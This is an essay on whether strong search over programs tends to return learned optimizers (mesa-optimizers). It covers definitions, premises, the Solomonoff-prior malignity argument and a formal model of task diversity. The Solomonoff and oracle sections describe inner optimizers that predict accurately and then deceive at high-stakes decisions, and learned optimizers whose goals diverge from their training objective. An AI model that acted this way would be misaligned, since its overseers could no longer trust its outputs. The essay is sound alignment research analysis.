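# The argument that strong search over programs tends to return optimizers

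## What the argument claims

According to a long-running argument, if a search over programs is strong and the tasks are varied, the winner will tend to be a program that itself searches. Such a program takes a problem, goes through possible answers or plans, and picks one that scores well. Many working systems are selected from a very large number of candidates, with no designer who plans how the winner will work. Engineers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until it gives good answers. Natural selection keeps the genomes whose carriers leave offspring. Theorists of prediction study ideal schemes that run through every possible computer program and keep the ones that fit the data. In each case, how the winner works inside is an open question, and the argument is a partial answer to it.

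The program space is the set of candidates, which may be programs, circuits, networks or genomes. The base optimizer is the outer process that chooses among them, and the base objective is the score it uses to rank them. An optimizer, with no qualifier, is a system that internally searches through options and picks those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, is an optimizer found by a base optimizer, and its inner objective is the one that steers its search.

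Suppose each task instance is a maze. A lookup table stores a route for every maze and computes nothing. A heuristic follows a fixed rule, such as keeping one hand on the wall, which works in many mazes without comparing alternatives. A route-finder explores paths from the entrance, drops those that hit dead ends and returns one that reaches the exit. Only the route-finder is an optimizer. According to the argument, a strong search for programs that solve many mazes will tend to return something like it.

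### The premises

The standard source is Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, who discuss the considerations one by one. Put in order, they make an argument with five premises:

1. The program space contains optimizers.
2. The task instances are too varied for stored answers to cover them.
3. Selection favours programs that are short and general.
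4. The programs have enough running time to carry out a search.
5. The base optimizer is strong enough to find the best candidates in the space.

Therefore the program that the base optimizer returns tends to be an optimizer.

The premise about the program space is easy to satisfy, but some kinds of model fail it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model that learns its output for each input separately can never be an optimizer, however long it is trained. Neural networks can be optimizers, and they cite TreeQN, a network whose designers built in a tree search over possible futures. Variety in the tasks matters because a program doesn't need to search to do simple ones. A few rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. Chess and Go have far too many positions for that, but a program can play well from all of them with one general method, which is to look ahead through possible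 moves with the help of heuristics.

A preference for short programs can partly substitute for varied tasks. The turn-by-turn route through a single long, complicated maze may take more bits to write down than a procedure that solves any maze. A base optimizer that strongly prefers short programs might then return the general procedure even if it has scored candidates on only one maze. But program length doesn't measure running time. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) illustrates this with bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. Bogosort may be the shortest sorting program, but it is far too slow to be practical. When computation is fixed, the steps used for search could instead be used by a better direct rule. Even where an optimizer would be the best candidate, a search that moves by small improvements may never reach it.

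Even with unlimited computing power, the argument has another gap, because a short, general program need not search. Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations, is short, works on many different systems, and computes the solution directly without comparing alternatives. The 2022 essay's author raises this example in the discussion below the text. The argument therefore needs a further assumption that the tasks have no such direct method, or at least none that the base optimizer finds as easily as a search. This assumption is unnecessary if "search" covers any general problem-solving algorithm, as in John Wentworth's broader usage in the same discussion. But that definition makes the conclusion less informative as well as easier to reach, since it no longer implies that the program compares anything.

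### Defining an optimizer by its structure

Hubinger and colleagues treat whether a system is an optimizer as "a property of its internal structure", meaning the algorithm it physically runs, whatever its outputs look like. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very well but runs no algorithm and has no options to choose from. The optimizer is the person who went through possible tools for holding water in and chose the cap. They say that neural networks that classify images are also generally optimized without being optimizers, because training reduces their errors but the finished network computes a label without searching for one.

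The example predates the paper. Filan had used it in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, crediting the researcher Abram Demski, as an objection to a family of definitions based on behaviour. These definitions say that a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system were absent or did something random. A screwed-on lid meets this condition. Filan concedes that the lid is a weak counterexample, because one proposed definition also requires that "optimizer" be the simplest description of the thing, and "rigid object of a certain shape" is simpler. His better case is his own liver, which is complicated. He could earn nothing without it, so his bank balance is far higher than it would be if the liver were missing or behaved differently, but nobody would call the liver an optimizer of his bank balance. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples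 for definitions of optimization*, Filan later gave the opposite kind of counterexample, systems that do optimize but don't meet the definitions. He borrowed the method from a thought experiment about moral responsibility. A backup would have secured the same outcome anyway, so removing the optimizer changes nothing.

How much the argument has to prove depends on how "optimizer" is defined. If the definition is purely behavioural, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The base optimizer selects for a high score, so the winner acts like something that aims at a high score, and the premises about brevity and running time aren't needed. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Filan put a version of this to Hubinger, asking why we shouldn't just reason about behaviour if training selects on behaviour. Hubinger answered that behaviour during training cannot distinguish a program that searches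 from a bundle of heuristics that gives the same outputs. The two may behave differently on new inputs, which are the ones people worry about. Which of them training returns depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tilt towards some programs over others that score equally well. To say whether that tilt favours optimizers, one has to know what an optimizer looks like inside and how simple it is.

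That is a good reason to define optimizers by structure, but nobody has turned "internally searches" into a test that one could apply to a given program. When Filan later reviewed his own post, he knew of no definition that refers to a system's mechanism and avoids his counterexamples. Hubinger and colleagues admit that without a precise definition, it would be hard to tell whether a given model is an optimizer.

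The structural definition also leaves out some capable systems. In *Selection vs Control*, a reply to the 2019 paper, Demski distinguishes selection, in which a process tries many explicit options and keeps the best, from control, in which a system steers along the only path it will ever take. A thermostat is a controller, and so is a plant, though a much more elaborate one. A guided missile may keep a simple model of its target's position and still compute its course by formula. None of these is an optimizer under the 2019 definition, although Demski thinks that systems start to resemble agents somewhere before the point where they search. So even if the argument failed completely, the winner might still not be a passive object like a bottle cap.

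### Three conclusions that need different support

"The winner is an optimizer" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often gets quoted as evidence for another.

The weakest version of the conclusion is that the winning program contains a search somewhere. A network might use heuristics for nearly everything and a small route-finder for one recurring sub-problem. All five premises still matter, but the premises about variety, brevity and running time only have to hold for the sub-problem. This version is the easiest to believe, but it implies little about how the program as a whole behaves.

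A stronger reading is that the program as a whole is a planner, meaning that it chooses what to do by searching over its own possible actions, using some model of what they lead to. A chess program, for example, is in Demski's terms a controller with a selection process inside, because it plays one real game but examines many imaginary ones before each move. A base optimizer will arrive at a planner only if the whole task is too varied for stored answers, one central search handles it more efficiently than many separate rules, and the program has time to run that search each time it acts. A proof that some component searches does not establish any of these conditions. Hubinger and colleagues mean something close to the planner when they say that a mesa-optimizer is a network that implements an optimization process, and warn against thinking of it as a "subagent" inside the network.

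The conclusion that causes the worry is different again: that the program pursues an objective other than the base objective. None of the five premises mentions objectives, so this needs more. There must be an inner objective in the first place, and the base optimizer must be unable to tell a wrong one from the right one. Hubinger and colleagues write the situation as two nested maximizations:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

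Here θ stands for the program's parameters, π for a policy (a rule that maps situations to actions), O_base for the base objective and O_mesa for the inner one. The program picks the policy that does best by O_mesa. The base optimizer scores that policy only by O_base, so inner objectives that lead to the same actions on the training instances get the same score.

It is easy to construct training environments in which different objectives lead to the same behavior. If every door in the training mazes is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" coincide until the program meets a blue door. In another of the paper's examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the base objective counts only whether the lamp is on. A program whose inner objective is button presses and one whose inner objective is lamplight both press the button as often as they can. The delay shows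 that the reward comes from the lamp, but a base optimizer that sees only actions cannot use this information to choose between the two programs.

Some of the premises that favour an optimizer do not favour one whose objective differs from the base objective. More variety in training strengthens the case for search, but it also makes it harder for a different objective to score well by coincidence. If the doors in training come in many colours, for example, "reach something red" stops scoring well. However, a more complex environment also offers more stand-ins for the base objective. A tight limit on running time makes a learned optimizer less likely, but it favours objectives that are quick to compute in any optimizer that does appear. Hubinger and colleagues call a penalty on time "a double-edged sword" for this reason. A mismatch also does not strictly require a search. Demski notes that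 a pure controller could push hard towards something nobody intended without explicitly planning to do so.

### From daemons to mesa-optimizers

The worry about mismatched objectives came before the argument about search. On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai asked the SL4 mailing list why humans are not "faithful servants of our genes", given that genes built human brains, and whether the answer held a lesson for people who hoped to build a friendly artificial intelligence. He reprinted the message in *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, where he says that it went mostly unnoticed and that he had largely forgotten it. He adds that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, probably reinvented the idea around 2016.

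Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with the claim that a system under a large amount of optimization pressure can turn into an optimizer, or even an intelligence. Yudkowsky called the result a daemon of the process that produced it. LessWrong Wiki's page of the same name dates the Arbital page to "probably" 2016. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, wrote two posts on daemons in February 2017.

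"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) kept the idea but replaced the name "daemon" with "mesa-optimizer". A footnote explains that "daemon" came from discussions of humans and evolution, and that its anthropomorphic connotations could mislead. "Mesa" was proposed as the opposite of "meta", since a mesa-optimizer sits one level below the optimizer that found it, while a meta-optimizer sits one level above the optimizer it tunes. Yudkowsky's page describes a daemon "erupting" and taking over the system around it, which suggests a creature, whereas "mesa-optimizer" refers to just one kind of algorithm that a search might return.

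### Why it matters for anyone who picks the best scorer

Suppose someone hopes to get a safe system by searching a rich program space and using whichever program performs best. In an essay for MIRI, Scott Garrabrant and Demski show how little testing can guarantee about a program that nobody can read. Say that a program should print only ones, and that a zero is a catastrophe. Some programs of length L print many ones and then a zero. Let BB(L) be the largest number of ones that any of these programs prints before its first zero. To be certain that a given program of that length is safe, a tester would have to watch it print BB(L) ones, and BB grows faster than any computable function. This is a worst case, and a program can contain a hidden fatal exception without being an optimizer. An optimizer adds to the problem because its failures need not be random. A capable program with the wrong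 inner objective may do the most damage exactly where conditions differ from the tests.

A critic of that proposal does not have to show that strong search "tends to" return optimizers. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, a 2021 essay by Demski, gives a shorter version of the argument: a rich space contains harmful optimizers, a powerful search keeps only the top scorers, and some of the harmful optimizers are among them, so the search might return one. Demski regards the arguments about variety and compression as illustrations of how this could happen. Refuting them would not show that the system is safe. That would require a positive argument that the search will not return a harmful optimizer, and Demski knew of none.

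Arbital had already listed four conditions that such an argument could rest on. The pressure could be reliably too weak to produce an optimizer, or the program space could be too restricted to contain one. Yudkowsky guessed that a three-layer network with no feedback loops and fewer than a trillion neurons would be safe. If an AI system is running the search, it could understand the danger well enough to avoid creating optimizers by accident, or it could create only optimizers that share its goals and safety properties. Yudkowsky says at least one of the four conditions should hold wherever anyone applies optimization pressure. A high score in testing does not establish any of them.

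## Describing the search to be judged

Two of the four conditions on Arbital concern the search itself. Its pressure may be too weak to create an optimizer, or its program space may be too restricted to contain one. Checking either condition for a particular search requires specifying the candidates, the score that ranks them and how strongly the search selects, any of which can make the argument fail.

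A search's strength can be roughly measured in bits of optimization, the number of times it halves the set of remaining candidates. A search that draws a billion random programs and keeps the best one applies about 30 bits. Suppose the shortest maze planner takes 400 bits to write. A random string of that length has one chance in 2^400 of being that planner, so a billion draws have about one chance in 2^370 of including it. Planners written in other ways improve the odds, but there would have to be an enormous number of them for the search to be likely to find one.

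Selection in rounds gets much more out of the same effort. A search that changes its current program slightly, compares the two versions and keeps the better one gains up to one bit per round, so a thousand rounds can supply a thousand bits. This requires a path of small improvements, which may not exist. Yudkowsky thought that the selection pressure in every system of his day was too weak to produce an optimizer, but he added that nobody could claim to know this. His remark is about ten years old and is not evidence about later training runs. He also gave no threshold of strength below which a given search cannot produce an optimizer, and one would be needed to rely on a search being too weak.

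Even a strong search may not return an optimizer if the score gives optimizers no advantage over other programs. For example, if all the walls of a maze connect to its outer boundary, a program that always follows the wall on one side will get out. If the score counts only exits, this program gets full marks, so a planner can at best tie with it. If the score also penalizes steps, the planner wins because the wall-follower walks into dead ends. The description of the score should also include any preference for short or fast programs, whether the designers added it or it comes from the way the search works.

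### A ladder of program spaces

Yudkowsky's condition on the space rules out any Turing-complete space, which is one that contains a program for everything a computer can compute. Many spaces are not Turing-complete, and they differ in how much a program can store and how many steps it can take in sequence.

Lookup tables do the least search themselves. A maze on a 5-by-5 grid has 40 places where an inner wall could stand, so there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, possible arrangements. A table with a route for each could match the best route-finder on every maze, but any search that produced those routes took place in the base optimizer.

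A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states, reads its input one symbol at a time and changes state by a fixed rule. With k states it can remember log₂ k bits. Wall-following takes only a few states. A route-finder that marks the cells it has visited needs 25 bits for the marks alone, so it needs at least 2^25 (about 34 million) states. A space of automata with a hundred states therefore excludes that route-finder. But without a cap on size, "finite automaton" excludes very little, since an ordinary computer with a fixed memory is, strictly speaking, a very large finite automaton.

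A fixed-depth network has a set number of layers, so it can take only that many steps in sequence, but each layer can do many computations in parallel. One layer could score a thousand stored options and the next few could pick the best, which already counts as comparing alternatives. The fixed depth rules out long searches in which each step depends on the one before. For example, a network that explores a maze outward by one cell per layer can't find a route longer than its depth. A wider network can join stretches of path it has already found, doubling its reach at each stage, so ten stages cover routes of 1,024 steps. Limiting depth therefore does little to limit search unless width is limited too. Yudkowsky's example of a probably safe network limits both, but its safety is a guess without a proof.

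Recurrent networks feed their results back in, so they can run the same few layers as often as a problem requires. A language model that writes out intermediate steps and reads them back has a loop of this kind, even though each pass through the network has a fixed depth. A recurrent network with finitely many neurons of finite precision is technically a finite automaton, but a thousand neurons with 16 bits each have 2^16,000 possible states, which is enough memory for a small maze planner.

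The broadest search space consists of arbitrary programs with unlimited memory. It contains every planner that anyone could write, so nobody can argue that the space is too restricted to include one. It also contains every lookup table and every wall-follower, and the search may still select one of those.

A large system may run several searches, and each needs its own description. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, discusses this under the name "subsystem alignment", the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. The parts can end up with their own aims in three ways. An agent that builds houses may start a sub-agent that cares only about stairs. An agent may be unable to pass its whole goal on to a part, and so give the part a stand-in goal. Or it may search a rich space for something that works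 and find an optimizer. The first two problems seem solvable where the designer, human or machine, creates each part on purpose. Search is harder to avoid, because designers turn to it after breaking a problem down as far as they can.

The survey also gives a reason to expect the inner objective to differ from the base objective, if the search finds an optimizer at all. A learned optimizer that repeated the whole outer search would be pointless, so it has to make the problem easier and will probably aim at something easier to optimize. The survey suggests studying restricted kinds of optimization, such as induction, the prediction of further data from past data. Theorists have an ideal method for induction, with no limits on the program space or the strength of the search.

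### Solomonoff induction

The task is to look at the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and give probabilities for the next bit. Solomonoff induction considers every program that could have produced the sequence so far and gives each one a weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight. This is also the chance of getting the program by flipping a coin for each bit. Write ℓ(p) for the length of program p, and x for the bits seen so far. The total weight behind x is

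M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The probability that the next bit is 1 is then M(x1) / (M(x0) + M(x1)), where x0 is x followed by a 0 and x1 is x followed by a 1.

Suppose the sequence so far is 0101 and only two programs fit it. A 5-bit program prints 01 forever, and a 9-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/512, a ratio of 16 to 1, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is 16/17, or about 94 per cent. The next bit will rule out one of the two programs.

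The method is strong in a precise sense. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives the general result for predictors that average over others. Let a predictor's loss at each step be −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that actually came. The average always gives a sequence at least w times the probability that any one member gives it, where w is that member's weight. Taking logarithms,

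loss of the average ≤ loss of the member + log₂(1/w).

For a program of length ℓ, the last term is ℓ bits. If a 200-bit program predicts the data perfectly, Solomonoff induction has a total loss of at most 200 bits, however long the sequence is.

No computer can carry this out. Sterkenburg presents a short proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by choosing at each step a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so the sequence is computable. Yet the predictor incurs a loss of at least one bit at every step and never learns the pattern. A method that learns every computable sequence therefore has to be uncomputable.

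Solomonoff induction also keeps every program that fits the data, each with a weight, instead of returning just one. The claim that strong search returns optimizers therefore becomes the claim that optimizers control a large share of the weight.

### Agents inside short programs

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that a strong search over programs might return optimizers. Mark Xu restated the argument and added estimates in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Suppose the task is to predict what a certain person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the universe from its beginning and reads off the typing. The second takes vastly longer to run, but it may be shorter, because the starting conditions of a universe may be simpler to describe than a room with a person in it. Solomonoff induction ignores running time, so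 the second program may get more weight. A third program simulates a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate ours and output what the person types.

The third program can be short even though it takes what looks like an absurd detour. Xu imagines a version of the language Python in which programmers have to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program would be to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and run it with a single command.

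A world with simple laws can take few bits to describe. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to how many live neighbours they have, and the rules fit into 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the programming language. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for a rule about which cell to read and how often, bringing the total to about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The 8 bytes are the least well supported figure, because Xu's reference points are small patterns that grow forever or copy themselves, and these fall far short of showing that an 8-by-8 pattern leads to intelligent life.

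If reasoning agents do evolve in such a world, they may discover that their physics is simple. They could then infer that a short program produces their world, and that their actions affect the predictions of anyone who uses Solomonoff induction. Some might want to influence events outside their world. They could look for a place where someone relies on these predictions for an important decision, and reproduce the data seen there in the cell that the program reads out, so that their program continues to fit the data. When the decision is about to be made, they would output whatever leads to the outcome they want.

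These agents need to predict well only in rare cases. Xu guesses that they would care about between one in a million and one in a billion universes, and about one in a thousand decisions within those. The universes they would care about are those where the users' version of the method gives the agents' world a large weight. By concentrating on these decisions, the agents gain a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, which is equivalent to about 30 to 40 bits of program length.

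Xu argues that a program which predicts correctly and then turns deceptive need not be longer than one which simply predicts correctly, because nobody has to write the deception into it. The program contains only laws, a starting state and a rule for reading out a cell, and the agents come up with the deception themselves.

### Two routes to an optimizer

The route-finder in the maze example is a planner because its code contains a routine for comparing routes, and that routine must help enough to justify its length. In Christiano's argument, the program simulates a world in which planners evolve, and its own code contains no such routine. The argument requires only a single long sequence rather than a diversity of tasks. The search must still prefer short programs and allow enough running time to simulate the history of a world, without penalizing programs for using it.

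Christiano's argument depends on planners who deliberately choose the program's output. It is not enough for the program to contain planners somewhere, since even the straightforward program that simulates our universe and reads off the typing contains planners, namely people. If planners who choose the output do exist, their goals differ from the search's objective, because evolution in their own world shaped those goals and they predict our data only as a means to them.

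### Objections to the second route

The agents live inside a program and can compute only what a program can, but the weights they are supposed to influence are uncomputable. So they cannot calculate the predictions exactly or simulate a world where someone uses them. The usual reply is that the agents don't have to be exact. By running more and more programs for longer and longer, they can find short ones that fit given data, and they may guess well enough which predictions matter.

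This deals with the logical difficulty but leaves a practical one. If the users of the predictions are also computable, they must rely on an approximation too. An approximation that answers in reasonable time will neglect programs that first simulate billions of years of history. The agents might then influence the ideal but not the methods that people actually use.

The agents' program also has to locate the prediction that matters, which takes bits. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes a comparison by Wei Dai for the simple case in which both worlds have the same laws:

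honest program: K(P) + K(IC_P | P) + K(Ptr_P | …)

agents' program: K(P) + K(IC_A | P) + K(Ptr_Sim | …)

K is the length of the shortest description, given whatever follows the bar. P is the laws of physics, IC is the starting conditions of each world, and Ptr is a pointer to the place in that world where the data come from. The laws cancel out, and the agents' technology adds nothing to the description length because it develops from the laws and the starting conditions. That leaves only the starting conditions and the pointers to compare.

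Wyeth at first rejected Christiano's argument because the agents also have to pick out our planet. He changed his mind when he considered which places they would simulate. An honest program has to pick out one sensor from a universe of mostly things like stars and dust. The agents care only about places where someone makes decisions, so their program doesn't have to specify most of that selection.

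Which program gets more weight, and by how much, depends on their exact lengths, which nobody knows to anything like the precision of the following invented example. Suppose the agents' world takes Xu's 128 bits, and singling out one prediction among the trillion or so that the agents want to influence takes another 40, for a total of 168 bits. If the honest program takes 200 bits, the agents' program has 2^32 times its weight, a factor of about four billion. If the honest program takes 150 bits, it has 2^18 times the weight of the agents' program, a factor of about 260,000.

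Timing adds to the uncertainty. The agents cannot control a cell that the program reads out before they exist. Xu replies that the honest program also needs a starting time, and that some huge numbers have short descriptions. Wyeth reports Demski's worry that a pointer to a very late time in the agents' world may still take too many bits.

Deception also reduces the agents' weight. Suppose the 200-bit honest program predicts the data perfectly. Whenever Solomonoff induction gives a probability of 1 per cent to a bit that then occurs, it loses about 6.6 bits, so it can make at most 30 errors of that size in total. Two commenters on Wyeth's essay disagree about how reassuring this bound is. The bound limits the number of errors but not their timing, so an agent could save one for the decision it cares about.

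The weights also depend on the choice of universal machine, the programming language used to measure length, and neither side can settle that choice by argument. According to the standard invariance theorem, changing the language changes the length of the shortest description of any string by at most a fixed constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence also changes only by a constant. This constant matters little in the long run, but it can outweigh everything else in a decision made today. Xu's shortest and longest versions of the Game of Life differ by 90 bytes, or 720 bits, which changes the weight by a factor of 2^720. One could even design a language in which the agents' world takes one bit to describe, or a million bits.

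Xu argues that this can help the agents, because they can look for users whose language happens to give the agents' world a short description. That helps only if such users exist and the agents can find them. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but concludes that Solomonoff induction "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

Some people think the argument doesn't need Solomonoff induction. Matolcsi, in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines a superintelligent oracle that people consult before deciding whether to go to war. The oracle reasons that simulators may have made millions of copies of such a moment, concludes that it is probably in one of them, and predicts whatever the simulators would want. This may be a good reason to distrust the oracle, but the oracle is a powerful reasoner from the start, so the story is no evidence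 that a search over programs would find one.

A bounded version of the ideal is more relevant to real searches. One of the commenters on Wyeth's essay proposes giving equal weight to all programs of some fixed length that run within a fixed time. This predictor is computable, and its errors have a similar bound relative to the efficient programs it includes. The other commenter points out that the time limit would usually exclude a simulation of our universe, which makes the route through evolved agents much harder, but thinks the search might instead find a better general prediction method, which would be an optimizer by the direct route if it worked by searching through hypotheses. The first commenter doubts this, because a general method running a particular rule is almost never the shortest way to write that rule. The second replies that in a moderately complex world, a description of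 the world can easily be longer than a method for learning about it. Which of them is right depends on how much a program would have to store if it couldn't work things out as it ran.

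## When task diversity favours a reusable search procedure

When a program has to solve many different problems, the base optimizer can work out the answers during selection and store them in the program, or the program can work out each answer when it runs. Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to show how the balance between the two shifts as the problems become more varied. They start from the hypothesis that a given level of performance requires a minimum number of bits of optimization, which either the base optimizer or the program can supply.

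### Deriving the model

Suppose there are N task instances, each of which needs a completely different policy, and the base optimizer can apply P bits of optimization in total. A reader commenting on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the version of the argument that Hubinger and colleagues posted online, pointed out that it isn't obvious how to count bits when the base optimizer is gradient descent. One answer in that discussion was to use the share of all possible parameter settings that score at least as well as the trained network. If that share is one in 1,024, training has applied 10 bits. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* itself takes P to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps.

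Let x be the number of bits of optimization that the finished program performs on each instance as it runs, and f(x) the number of bits the base optimizer must spend to get a program that can do this. That leaves P − f(x) bits for tuning the program's stored policies. Since the instances share nothing, a bit spent on one doesn't help with the others, so each instance gets (P − f(x))/N. The program's own search starts afresh on every instance and contributes the full x each time. The total per instance is

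T(x) = (P − f(x))/N + x, where f(x) cannot exceed P.

The base optimizer chooses the amount of search, x, that maximizes T. One more bit of search adds 1 to T and subtracts f′(x)/N, where f′(x) is the number of bits of selection needed to produce that extra bit. More search therefore increases T as long as the next bit requires fewer than N bits of selection.

If every bit of search uses the same amount, k, of the budget, then f(x) = kx and the total becomes P/N + x(1 − k/N). When N is below k, any search lowers the total, so the best program does none. The total is highest with the whole budget in search when N is above k. For example, if k = 100 and P = 10,000, a program that only searches provides 100 bits per instance, however many instances there are. Stored answers provide 200 bits per instance with 50 instances, but only 10 with 1,000.

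A more realistic assumption is that each further bit uses more of the budget than the last. With f(x) = x² and the same budget, the next bit uses 2x, so the best x is N/2 until x reaches 100 and the budget runs out.

| Instances (N) | Best x | Total bits per instance | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search supplies half a per cent of the total with ten instances, 40 per cent with a hundred, and all of it with two hundred or more.

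This cost function understates the bits needed to start searching, because an incomplete route-finder finds no routes. Suppose that any search needs 2,000 bits before it does anything useful. The best program for ten instances then does no search. At N = 100, search is still better, but only by 105 bits to 100, and the break-even point is about 89 instances.

### Does the cost of search stay fixed?

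The model assumes that f doesn't depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same in any environment. A commenter on the online version called an early wording of this "blatantly false". A practical search needs knowledge about the problems it will meet, or it has to redo work the base optimizer has already done. For example, finding the longest path through a network is hard in general but easy if the network is directed and has no loops. A search that exploits this takes little compute but fails on other networks. The reply was that the cost will vary, but that environments differ mainly in how much optimization they need. The commenter had a strong intuition that the opposite was true, and neither side offered a measurement.

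In the linear case, search has the advantage whenever N is greater than k, so the result depends on how fast k grows with N. If k = 50 + N/2, because each new instance adds a little to the information the search requires, search has the advantage above 100 instances. If k = 2N, it never does. The argument can therefore hold even if k depends on N, as long as k grows more slowly than N.

The same commenter pointed out that search works on a new problem only if the program can tell what its options are, what they lead to and how good the results would be. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, gets the rules of the game from its programmers, so its simulated moves are always correct. A program that isn't given such rules must also learn how its world works, and if each instance has its own rules, the amount it has to learn grows with N.

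### Do the bits simply add up?

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how the two levels trade off in the board game Hex. Jones trained about 200 agents with AlphaZero's method, in which a network guides a tree search written by the programmer, and varied how much some of them searched during play. Ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much search at equal strength. Jones suggests that the rates are so similar because search during play has to optimize for only one position, while training has to optimize for all of them. The model divides by N for the same reason, but Jones did not test this interpretation. Jones's result also relates multiples of computation, whereas the model makes P proportional to the number of training steps.

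In chess, the value of search depends on how good the network already is. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament between chess programs with and without search. Adding 400 simulations per move raised AlphaZero's Elo rating from 1777 to 2470, a gain of 693 points. The same number of simulations raised Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program with a stronger network, from 2292 to 2858, a gain of 566. Returns also diminish as search increases. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) gained 1,593 Elo points going from no search to 100,000 searches per move, but only 137 of them came from the last tenfold increase.

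These results make it doubtful that a bit of search is worth a fixed amount, though they don't refute the formula, because they are measured in Elo points rather than bits. The two levels also work together, since the search uses the network to choose which moves to examine. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that an improved network added over 100 Elo points to Leela with its search running.

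Running time limits x, as Hubinger and colleagues note. If a program searches by brute force, every extra bit doubles the number of candidates it must examine. Twenty bits require about a million candidates and a hundred bits about 10^30, so the x of 100 in the table is possible only for a search that can rule out most candidates without examining them. With a cap of 20 bits, the total at N = 1,000 drops from 100 to 29.6, which is still nearly three times what stored answers provide.

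### A good heuristic fits the formula as well as a search does

The largest gap in the model is that the derivation doesn't require x to come from a search. It could come from any routine that the base optimizer has to find only once and the program can use on every instance. Examples are following the wall of a maze and the direct method for solving linear equations.

To see what difference this makes, add a general heuristic that supplies h bits on each instance and costs g(h):

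T = (P − f(x) − g(h))/N + x + h.

Task diversity favours a reusable procedure, but whether that procedure is a search depends on how much general heuristics can supply. Suppose that N = 1,000, and that each bit supplied per instance takes 20 bits of selection with a heuristic and 100 with search. Then 10,000 bits of selection can provide either 500 bits per instance through the heuristic or 100 through search, so the best program doesn't search at all. It includes search only if general heuristics reach a limit. If the best heuristic can supply no more than 30 bits, it uses 600 bits of selection, and the remaining 9,400 provide 94 bits through search.

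One commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* thinks that heuristics can go arbitrarily far, given a large enough network and enough training. Another replied with a game designed to make heuristics fail. On each turn, a player adds an A or a B to a string, and a scrambling function called SHA-256 then replaces the string with a new one that has no visible relation to the old. After ten turns, the first bit of the result decides who wins. If the game always starts from an empty string, players can face only 1,023 positions, and a lookup table can cover them. The second commenter also proposed a one-player version that starts from a random string. A lookup table is hopeless for this version, and a rule that doesn't compute the scrambling should win about half the time. A program that tries out sequences of letters needs about two attempts on average to find a winning one. The first commenter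 accepted the example and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but didn't know how to define them.

Chess is a better test, because its positions have a lot in common but still reward looking ahead. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network that learned to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess engine, would evaluate each legal move. Without a built-in search, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. In a tournament rated on a different scale, it scored 2299, while the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data scored 2711. Doubling the network from 136 million parameters added only 40 points.

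So a network can store a lot of good chess, though this one did not store everything that Stockfish's search finds. It is less clear that the network plays without any search. It scores each of about 30 legal moves and the program plays the best, which amounts to about 5 bits of selection. Monroe and colleagues also cite evidence of learned planning inside one of Leela's networks. The training data also came from a search, since it consisted of Stockfish evaluations that took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), the strongest chess network that plays without search also learned by imitating search. Bits that a search produces during training can end up as stored heuristics, and the model has no term for this.

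### Estimating the effective number of tasks

N is the number of instances that need different policies, which can be far smaller than the total number of instances. Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, each empty or holding one of two marks, so there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 arrangements. But a few rules cover all of them: complete a line if possible, block the opponent's line, make or prevent a double threat, and otherwise prefer the centre and then the corners. The effective N is therefore closer to ten than to 19,683, and a base optimizer would gain little by selecting a program that searches.

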